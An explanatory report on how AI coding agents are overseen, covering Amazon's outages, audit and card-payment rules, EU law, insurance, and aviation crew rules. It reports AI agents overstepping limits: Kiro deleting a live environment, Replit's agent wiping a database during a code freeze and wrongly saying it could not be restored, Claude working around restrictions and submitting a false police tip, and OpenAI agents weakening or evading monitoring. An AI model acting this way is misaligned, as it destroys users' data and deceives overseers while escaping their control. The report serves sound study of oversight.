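Amazon blamed user error, not AI. A misconfigured role had given the engineer broader permissions than expected, and the company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Kiro asks for authorization before it acts by default. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

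Both accounts attribute the damage to excessive permissions, but they differ mainly over whether it matters that an agent, rather than a person, used those permissions. An engineer could also have deleted the environment, but might have hesitated after realizing that customers were using it. Brent Ellis, an analyst quoted in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, argues that people act with some understanding of the wider system, while an AI uses whatever it has access to in order to achieve its goal.

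Amazon then added staff training and made peer review mandatory for production access, which is the ability to change systems that customers use. The new review is a human checkpoint that suits this kind of failure, because a colleague who has to approve the deletion of a live environment can see the danger at once, while a reviewer would have to search the billing fix to find a misplaced key.

The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant. Amazon called the claim that the disruption had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told the technology news site GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

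### The March outages

On 2 March 2026, Amazon's online store began showing customers wrong delivery times at checkout. The Indian broadcaster NDTV, relaying internal documents that Business Insider had obtained, reported that the incident led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, was one of the triggers. Three days later, a second outage stopped customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for about six hours, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. Somebody had deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

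The second outage accounted for about 98% of the orders lost in the two outages, and the documents attribute it to a skipped process. According to Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, the rule that two people must authorize a change was missing or bypassed in some of the failures. Others spread widely because control planes, the programs that manage many systems at once, lacked safeguards.

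Faults like these can happen without AI, as in the trading firm Knight Capital's faulty software release in 2012. AI may still have contributed indirectly at Amazon. NDTV notes that the company's engineers were shipping more code with AI's help, and that this had caused problems for ordinary review.

### The report of a sign-off rule, and Amazon's denial

Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the briefing note described a "trend of incidents" that affected many systems or customers at once, and mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of their features. It listed new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards were not yet fully established, as a contributing factor. The newspaper also reported that the note contained a new rule from Dave Treadwell, the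 senior vice president responsible for the store's technology, requiring junior and mid-level engineers to have a more senior engineer sign off any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting, citing the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the note.

Amazon publicly disputed much of this. It said that the outages were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the mistake did more damage than Amazon's systems should have allowed. The company said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon also told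 Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that the meeting was a regular weekly review and that the Financial Times had since corrected some of its initial claims.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because a change can be AI-assisted without containing any AI-written code. Amazon's statement that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, since an AI tool gave the bad advice, although the wiki it drew on could also have misled an engineer who read it directly.

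The newspaper's and Amazon's accounts of the sign-off rule contradict each other. The newspaper was describing an internal note and Amazon was describing its policy, so Treadwell may have written the rule down without the company ever applying it, but that is a guess. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the senior reviews as fact and concludes that Amazon was putting people back in the loop. The disputed rule is weak evidence for that conclusion, and another set of rules supports it better.

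### The 90-day reset

The internal documents that Business Insider obtained announced "temporary safety practices" meant to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the store. For 90 days, the practices covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers. Engineers had to record each change in an approval tool, get two people to review it, and follow central reliability rules that an automated system enforced.

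Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports both these rules and Amazon's denial that it required senior sign-off. The two are consistent because the reset depended on which system a change affected, not on the engineer's seniority or use of AI. An engineer changing the checkout needed two reviewers whether they made the change by hand or used an agent. That was sensible, given that the larger outage apparently came from a skipped approval.

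It is also easy to justify on cost. If each lost order cost Amazon $1 in profit, the two outages cost about $6.4 million, enough for 107,000 reviews at the $60 assumed in the cost formula. That is more than three reviews a day for each of the 335 systems throughout the 90 days. The real loss may have been smaller, because some customers probably ordered later.

Extra reviewers wouldn't have prevented every failure. A reviewer who consulted the same outdated wiki might have approved the engineer's mistake. The 5 March change had skipped an existing process, so adding another approval would have helped only if software enforced it, as branch protection does.

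### Amazon's position since the outages

A reset that began in mid-March would have ended in mid-June. Treadwell had promised "more durable solutions", including fixed rules and AI agents, so the added reviewers were a stopgap from the start.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said in June that "we're not huge fans of human-in-the-loop" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). He said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He would keep such approvals for cases that absolutely need them. Requiring two reviewers for a change to the checkout might still qualify, since they would make far fewer decisions than someone who approves every command.

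The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* describes the controls Amazon prefers. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions. Each agent has a maximum set of permissions, which a further policy narrows to fit the task. Each agent also has its own identity, so the logs show when it acted on behalf of an engineer. GitHub's records at Bashi AI lacked this distinction. At Amazon, the person who deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does, however a court might decide liability.

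Brandwine's example of a failure closely resembles the December incident. An agent that has to upgrade a database settles on deleting and recreating it. Refusing permission doesn't help much, because the agent looks for another way to do the same thing. Amazon got much better results by explaining to the agent that the deletion would disrupt a live system. A fixed ban on deleting live environments might have stopped Kiro despite the engineer's excessive permissions, unless it found a way around the ban.

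Meanwhile, Amazon kept encouraging its engineers to use AI. Before the March outages, it aimed for 80% of its developers to code with AI at least once a week, according to the Financial Times. In an October memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) told engineers that AI would be "at the center of software engineering practice". Terkowitz recommended judging engineers by long-term outcomes and called token use and counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures.

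*Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that Amazon has not abandoned those measures. The memo still encourages managers to compare their heaviest and lightest AI users. In May, the company had shut down an unofficial leaderboard after employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb it. The outages led Amazon to tighten the rules for its critical systems but did not reduce its commitment to agents.

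### Replit's separate databases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from a user's description. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the app's live database anyway. The deleted records covered more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he was able to recover it.

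Lemkin had told the agent to wait for human approval, but nothing in the software enforced that instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one. He also promised easier restoration from backups and a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. The mode is optional, and it doesn't require anyone to approve the agent's work at other times.

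Separating the databases made it safer to leave the agent unattended. In September 2025, Replit released a new version, Agent 3, which it advertised as able to work by itself for up to 200 minutes.

### Monitoring at OpenAI and isolation at Anthropic

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

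OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents also weakened its safety monitoring in some cases. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test in which two outside researchers found several other gaps that could let an agent avoid monitoring. When the test began, OpenAI did not monitor reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it now monitors every such run and every evaluation.

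This widened what OpenAI monitors. A person may be informed of what an agent does, but the agent doesn't have to wait for anyone's approval. Monitoring limits damage only if someone or something responds quickly to an alert.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case, Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic chose isolation as its limit after these incidents.

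Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This affects customers little because none of them depends on an evaluation, although tests without the live internet may reveal less about how an agent treats real websites. The suspension doesn't cover ordinary internal use, where some of the actions took place. Isolation can also fail. In several earlier cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and it broke into real systems.

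### How often a person came back

The table shows the main changes after each incident.

| Incident | Main changes afterwards | New required human decision |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Peer review for production access, staff training | Yes |
| Amazon's store, March 2026 | Two reviewers, documentation and automated checks for critical systems | Yes, for 90 days |
| Replit, July 2025 | Separate databases, easier restoration, optional planning mode | No |
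| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI's wider automated monitoring | No |
| Real websites, disclosed October 2026 | No live internet in Anthropic's internal evaluations | No |

Two of the five responses brought back human approval, both at Amazon, and one was temporary. Amazon already had a two-person approval practice that it could restore or enforce. Its changes to live systems were also separate events, so each could wait for a colleague's approval. An agent browsing websites may take hundreds of small actions, and asking someone to approve each one would cause the same approval fatigue that led Anthropic to have a classifier judge Claude Code's actions.

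It is too early to judge how long most of these limits will last. Amazon gave no end date for peer review at AWS, and Anthropic's suspension and OpenAI's wider monitoring are at most a few months old. Limits built into a product, such as Replit's separate databases, seem more likely to last than extra review, because they don't slow down every change.

Five well-known incidents are also a poor guide to how companies usually respond. Companies choose what to disclose, and one that publishes its failures can look worse than one that does not. The December interruption became widely known only in February, after employees spoke to a newspaper.

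The incidents also don't show how often agents fail, because nobody outside the companies knows how many actions or changes the agents made without trouble. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Roytburg reports four high-severity incidents at Amazon's store in a single week, and Amazon says only one of the recent incidents involved AI. If AI tools had assisted half of all changes, AI-assisted changes would have caused serious incidents at a third of the rate of other changes. If they had assisted only a tenth, AI-assisted changes would have caused them at three times the rate of other changes. With only four incidents, either difference could easily be due to chance.

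## Liability, audit rules and insurance

Amazon set its own 90-day review rule and could let it lapse. A company has less freedom when a customer's auditor, a card network, a court or an insurer demands a check. Some of these outsiders want a human decision at a particular step, while others only make the company pay for the harm its software does and let it choose how to prevent that harm.

### SOC 2 and the second reviewer

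Many business customers ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's controls, though no law requires one. The criteria come from the *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), published by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. A company meets CC8.1, the criterion for software changes, if it "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" in a way that serves its objectives.

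The criterion includes approval, but it doesn't specify who must approve or require the approver to be someone other than the author. The AICPA also publishes "points of focus", which describe what a good control usually looks like, and it revised them in 2022. According to *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, by the audit firm Wolf & Company, they now call for separation of duties, so that nobody can approve or test their own work. But the AICPA's 2020 text says that using the criteria "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed". *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) notes that the 2022 revision didn't change the criteria themselves.

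Commentators often describe the rule as stricter than it is. The software blog tianpan.co (2026) quotes CC6.1 and CC8.1 as requiring "authorized personnel" to review and approve all code changes, but the sentence it quotes appears in neither criterion. The blog argues more convincingly that auditors value an approval because it identifies someone who understood the change and can answer for it.

Second-person review is popular partly because it is easy to prove. Branch protection enforces it, and GitHub records every approval. *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)*, from another audit firm, Sensiba, lists it as one of four main methods. The other three are enforcing approval of each release, keeping developers from releasing to the live system, and setting up alerts for code changes and deployments.

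A company's own promises can be stricter than CC8.1. In a SOC 2 examination, the company's objectives include its commitments to customers. If the billing company has promised that a second engineer approves every change, a merge approved only by Copilot or Claude breaks that promise. If it has instead described a control in which a model approves low-risk changes, CC8.1's wording doesn't forbid it, but the auditor must still be satisfied that the control works.

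Compliance software can add requirements beyond the audit criteria. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the forum of the compliance-software company Vanta, a user considering AI-only review for some changes asked whether anyone had passed an audit that way. They also asked how to stop Vanta's pull-request test from flagging every automated merge as a failure. A company that accepts the test's default settings may keep a second reviewer even though the SOC 2 criteria don't mention one.

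### The payment-card standard

Card networks require businesses that handle card data to follow PCI DSS, a standard that would probably cover the billing service. Requirement 6.2.3 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) calls for a review of custom software before release, to find and correct security weaknesses. The review may use "either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both", so a model can do it.

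Requirement 6.2.3.1 adds conditions that apply only "if manual code reviews are performed". Someone other than the author, with knowledge of secure coding, must review the change, and management must approve it before release. The approving manager cannot be the author or the reviewer, so a manual review involves three people. A company that replaced its human reviewers with a model would have fewer conditions to meet under this part of the standard.

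This rule too is often overstated. SecurityMetrics' *Code Reviews*, updated in November 2026, says that someone other than the author must review all custom code, "manually or automatically". It cites requirement 6.3.2, a rule number from an older version of the standard. The current version requires a reviewer other than the author only for manual reviews.

Changes still need approval when their review is automated. Requirement 6.5.1 calls for "documented change approval by authorized parties" before any change to a live system, and 6.5.4 separates roles so that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed". According to the standard, two people would then have to collude to hide fraud. Very small teams may use other controls, such as giving one developer separate accounts for development and production.

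Neither requirement explicitly limits authorized parties to people, but the PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* come close to doing so. They advise against letting AI give management-level approvals, because an AI system cannot accept responsibility. They also advise against fully automating the path from writing code to deploying it, and recommend that one named person be accountable for what the AI does.

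The principles are guidance, not requirements, and they allow AI to contribute to an approval decision and carry out the work afterwards. In an example about installing patches, human authorization can range from separate approval for each system to a single blanket approval. If an assessor also accepted blanket approval for new code, one human approval could cover a thousand merges.

### Controls on financial reporting

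The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of US public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The Act doesn't mention code review, but it is relevant because billing software and similar systems produce revenue figures, which an unauthorized code change could falsify.

*A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, states the principle that no employee or group should be able "to perpetrate and to conceal errors or fraud" in their normal work. Companies therefore divide four duties among different people: holding assets, authorizing transactions, recording them and verifying them.

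For separation of duties, a reviewer's independence matters as much as skill at finding bugs. Suppose an engineer writes a change that sends some refunds to a private account. A model reviewing the change might well detect this, but if the engineer can edit the model's instructions, one person controls both the change and its approval. Mawer found that Anthropic's starter policy had this kind of gap, because it let authors change agents' instruction files without a colleague's review. A model's approval could support separation of duties only if the author had no control over the model's instructions, settings or account.

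| Rule | What the text demands | Whether a model's approval can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | Approval, with no approver specified | Possibly, if the company describes the control that way and the auditor accepts it |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3 | A manual or automated review | Yes, a model can do the review |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 | A second person and a manager, if the review is manual | No |
| PCI DSS 6.5.1 | Approval by authorized parties | Doubtful, given the council's guidance |
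| Sarbanes-Oxley | Effective controls over financial reporting | Possibly, if the author can't influence the model and the auditor agrees |

### European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance on it, override its output and stop it. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in certain regulated products.

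The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include writing code. If a bank has an agent write a credit-scoring model, Article 14 covers human oversight of the model's scores, such as a loan officer's power to overrule them, rather than an engineer's review of the code before it is merged. The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for verifying and testing their designs, but it doesn't say that a person must read the code.

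These obligations were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. Someone harmed by a defect can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, and the manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

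The directive covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. A family whose stored photographs were lost after a faulty update might have a claim. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so customers who were charged twice would need another legal basis for their claims.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can't defend a defective product by showing that a careful engineer approved it, and a product isn't defective merely because nobody read its code. The directive therefore raises the cost of a fault (L in the cost formula) without favoring human review over tests or proofs. Records still matter, because a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

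### US law and vendors' contracts

No US federal statute assigns liability for an agent's defective code outside fields with their own rules, such as securities trading and medical devices. An agent isn't a legal person, so a customer would sue the software's seller, and perhaps the agent's vendor. The seller can't escape its contracts by blaming an agent. Stanford Law School therefore overstates the doubt about the seller when it considers it unclear whether the engineers, the AI provider or the seller would be liable for an error that no human saw.

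Claims outside contract are less certain. US courts disagree about whether software counts as a product for strict liability. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but that early ruling did not settle the question. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as the loss from the double charges.

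Where a negligence claim is possible, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand's test, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), treats failure to take a precaution as negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. This is close to the cost formula, except that it counts harm to everyone, not just to the company. In the earlier example, a $60 review would prevent $140 of expected harm, most of it to customers, so skipping the review would fail Hand's test even though it saves the company money.

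Courts apply the test loosely, and few companies have the figures to apply it. A customer's lawyer could instead cite LeadDev's survey as evidence that human review is still normal practice. That argument would weaken as more companies stopped doing human review.

Contracts often settle liability before a dispute reaches court. According to Stanford Law School, vendors still sell software under the "as is" terms and liability limits they have used for decades, even when no person has read the code. AI companies' business terms typically make the customer responsible for checking output and cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees. If the billing company paid $856 a month for each of 20 engineers, the cap would be about $205,000. That exceeds the $75,000 loss from the double charges, but the company would first need a valid claim, which the vendor's disclaimers are meant to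 prevent.

Stanford Law School suggests that a confident vendor could offer a new kind of warranty, based on test results or the accuracy of its simulated services, but found no vendor that had done so. Investors might see such a warranty as voluntarily taking on liability, and insurers would not know how to price it.

### What insurers exclude

Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These exclusions would matter little for the double charges, because general liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage. A software company usually insures against customers' financial losses with an errors-and-omissions policy. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for these policies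 that applies to almost any use of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose cover for a faulty change even if two engineers had read it.

Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re, for example, insures the performance of AI models after assessing them. Insuring a whole product whose code nobody reads is different, and Stanford Law School says underwriters have no category for it.

An insurer could make human review a condition of cover, much as cyber insurers ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, but there is little sign yet that insurers do this for merges. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to give up the policy. A company that told its insurer a person approved every merge could lose its cover in the same way if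 its agents were submitting the approvals, as they did at Bashi AI.

### A graduated scheme for regulated code

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes varying the human role with the regulatory risk of each task. Kang starts from a 2025 Bank of Thailand policy that requires human participation when banks use AI for strategic functions, such as approving credit or transfers, and extends this principle to agents that write the code behind those functions.

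The scheme classifies a task by four features: whether it affects a strategic function, how directly it affects customers, whether the bank can reverse it without harming them, and how sensitive the data is.

| Tier | Code covered | What the agent does | What a person decides | Bank example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strategic functions | Stops before writing code | The approach, then the deployment | Changing the credit approval threshold |
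| 2 | Code that affects customers directly, or indirectly with personal data or irreversible effects | Writes and tests alone | The deployment | Updating the transfer screen in a banking app |
| 3 | Most internal code | Writes, tests and deploys | Nothing, unless monitoring finds a problem | Adding a field to an internal log |

Every tier produces a record of the classification, the agent's work, the tests and the security scans. Tiers 1 and 2 also record the reviewer's identity and a signed authorization. The billing fix affects customers directly but isn't a strategic banking function, so it belongs in Tier 2. An engineer would approve its deployment after seeing the test results.

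Kang intends uncertain cases to go to Tier 1, but the classification rules don't always send them there. A program applies the rules in order and stops at the first match, and it checks for uncertainty only after the main Tier 2 rules. A customer-facing task that might be strategic can therefore end up in Tier 2.

The same ordering contradicts Kang's claim that more risk never means less oversight. Internal code that connects directly to a strategic function goes to Tier 1. If that code were also customer-facing, it would match a Tier 2 rule first and get less oversight. Running the checks for uncertainty and direct connections before the Tier 2 rules would fix both problems.

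Kang estimates that the scheme would preserve about 91% of the speed of agents working without it. This assumes that 70% of tasks fall in Tier 3 and run at 98% of full speed, 20% fall in Tier 2 and run at 85%, and 10% fall in Tier 1 and run at 55%. For a company with 60% of its tasks in Tier 2 and 30% in Tier 3, the same speeds give 86%. Kang assumed these speeds and has no data from a company using the scheme.

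A type of task can move to a lighter tier after 20 clean deployments in a row, if reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% of changes and the compliance staff agree. Twenty is a small number, because even if 1% of deployments contained a serious fault, the chance of 20 clean ones in a row would be 82%. The rejection limit is a worse test, because a reviewer who approves every change without reading it will always stay under the limit.

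Kang also links Tier 1 to Article 14 of the AI Act. But Article 14 concerns oversight of an AI system in use, and Kang's scheme covers only how agents write and deploy code. A bank could follow the scheme and still have to give its loan officers a way to overrule the finished system.

### Signatures and scrutiny

All these rules can lead people to approve actions they haven't reviewed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* similarly argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic would prefer rules based on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. It has a commercial interest in this position because it sells agents that work faster with fewer approvals, but its trial, in which paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through, supports the argument.

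The argument is weaker against a single approval before a merge or release, but the card standard's guidance warns of the danger even there. It describes code review as tiring and recommends small changes, reviewers who know the application, and attention to their workload. A company can ignore these recommendations and still have a valid approval on record. Kang would track how long reviewers spend and how often they change something, which would expose a two-second approval but not a reviewer who leaves the page open without reading it.

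Defenders of required approval can reply that a named person has a reason to look at what they approve, and some evidence supports them. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors from over-relying on an automated aid when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

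But a name on an approval doesn't create that kind of accountability by itself, as the records at Bashi AI showed. An engineer has much more reason to simulate a slow payment before approving the fix if they will have to explain a double charge to customers than if the company checks only that an approval exists.

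## How aviation and driverless cars set the human role

Auditors and courts can penalize a software company for skipping a check, but they rarely stop it from releasing its code. Airlines and robotaxi companies, by contrast, need permission before they can operate. In both fields, automation does most of the flying or driving and people can die when it fails, yet airliners carry two pilots while some robotaxis have no driver.

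### What the autopilot does and what the pilots do

An autopilot holds an aircraft's height, direction and speed, and follows the route the pilots have entered. On most airline flights it flies the aircraft from shortly after takeoff until the last few minutes, and automatic landing can cover those minutes too. Radio beams from the airport show whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway and above or below the correct descent path. An altimeter measures the distance to the ground so that the computers can raise the nose at the right moment. Two or more autopilots usually run together, so that a single failure near the ground doesn't end the landing. Crews land by hand most of the time and use automatic landing mainly in fog, at airports with the right equipment.

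Aircraft can do more than this. The British magazine FLYER describes an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while its two pilots' hands hovered over the controls.

Pilots still decide what the machine should do. They set up the autopilot, watch it, talk to air traffic controllers, and choose where to go when a storm blocks the route or a passenger has a heart attack. The second pilot shares this work, checks the first pilot's decisions, and takes over if the first pilot collapses.

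European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). US airlines also need at least two. Early long-distance airliners also carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, but airlines dropped each one as equipment took over the job. The main American pilots' union fought the removal of the flight engineer, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new jets. Union warnings therefore don't prove that a smaller crew is unsafe. However, going from two pilots to one would remove the crew's ability to check each other.

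### The proposal to fly with one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed two further crew reductions to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which writes Europe's aviation safety rules. Under extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other slept. Under single-pilot operations, which might follow, one pilot would fly alone for the whole flight.

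Very long flights now carry three or four pilots so they can take turns resting, and the cruise proposal might let two do the job. In 2021, Reuters reported that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on such a system for the A350, though the airline said it had not committed to using it. Rutten and colleagues, however, expected no economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer shifts, and they found no sign that regulators planned to.

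The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says the proposal aims to lengthen shifts and that the industry intends to move to single-pilot flight next. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the transport workers' federation ITF calls reduced crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation". Both groups represent workers whose jobs are at stake, so their safety claims need support from other sources.

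EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study whether a flight with one pilot resting for about 150 minutes could be as safe as a flight with two pilots at the controls. The researchers reviewed earlier work, surveyed pilots, interviewed manufacturers, and ran two simulator experiments, one in an A320 and one in an A350. European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes. The proposal would allow a longer rest, taken outside the cockpit.

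The results raised several problems:

- **Collapse.** In an older simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could match a colleague. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but if a pilot collapsed at a random moment, the next visit would come 7.5 minutes later on average, five times as long.
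- **Fatigue.** In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot flying, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
- **Waking up.** People think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot has about 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask.
- **Checking.** During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.

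Some results were more favorable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well with or without an interrupted rest beforehand. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and the experiment had few participants.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, which is a weaker finding than that the proposal is dangerous. They could not test the new systems meant to support a lone pilot because the manufacturers had not given them details. EASA accepts this limitation, since its own conclusion applies to "the current cockpit design". It now wants manufacturers to prove any new equipment, such as monitors that detect a sleeping pilot, on flights that still have two pilots. It will consider smaller crews only if that experience shows a safety benefit.

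AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) attributes the pause to both safety concerns and union opposition. The unions did campaign, but the reasons given in the study would be enough to justify the pause.

Airliners still need two pilots in 2026. EASA is preparing requirements for AI in particular areas of aviation, and companies demonstrated cockpit systems at an event in Cologne (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*), but neither development removes a pilot.

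The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) even requires a second pilot again in some small jets. For 40 years, it had let qualified pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, although the manufacturer had certified the jets for two. It withdrew that permission in September 2026, affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Less than a month later, the head of the FAA supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flight again (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). The second pilot's return may therefore be temporary, like Amazon's extra reviewers.

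### When the autopilot hands back control

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the computers received conflicting readings. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented the plane from stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

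The aircraft was flying normally, and the readings recovered within about a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, but none of the three pilots recognized the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone aboard.

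French investigators reported in 2012 that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, the lack of practice that Bainbridge had described. The stall alarm was also confusing. It sounded for nearly a minute, but stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer rejected the reading. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose enough for the alarm to start again.

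The crash slightly weakens the case for two pilots, because neither co-pilot corrected the other's mistake. It also weakens the case for having one pilot during cruise, because it shows that a pilot returning from rest may understand little of an emergency already under way. The crew needed better practice and clearer information, and having a second pilot doesn't guarantee either.

### When the machine takes over from the pilot

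In some small aircraft, control can also pass from the pilot to the automation. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, sells a system called Autoland that can land a plane whose pilot has collapsed. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it starts by itself if the pilot stops responding. Autoland picks an airport based on the weather, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands, and stops the engine.

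US regulators first approved Garmin's Autoland system in 2020. Garmin confirmed the system's first use in a real emergency in December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure on the way to the Denver area. The operator said the system had started automatically, and that both pilots were conscious but chose to leave it on.

Regulators have accepted a system that lands an aircraft without human help in an emergency, but they won't accept an airliner cruising with one pilot and an autopilot. These decisions are consistent because the emergency system only has to do better than an aircraft with no working pilot, while the cruise proposal has to match two qualified pilots. A software team could similarly let a program revert a failing release at night, when nobody would otherwise respond for an hour, without letting it approve new releases during the day.

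### Who must respond when a driving system fails

The six levels of driving automation, which Shapiro borrowed for coding agents, come from the standard SAE J3016. Its 2021 text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, defines each level by the roles the driver and the system play in driving and in the fallback, which is what happens when the system fails or reaches a situation it can't handle.

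| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who provides the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system each do part | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, in limited conditions | System | Driver, when asked |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

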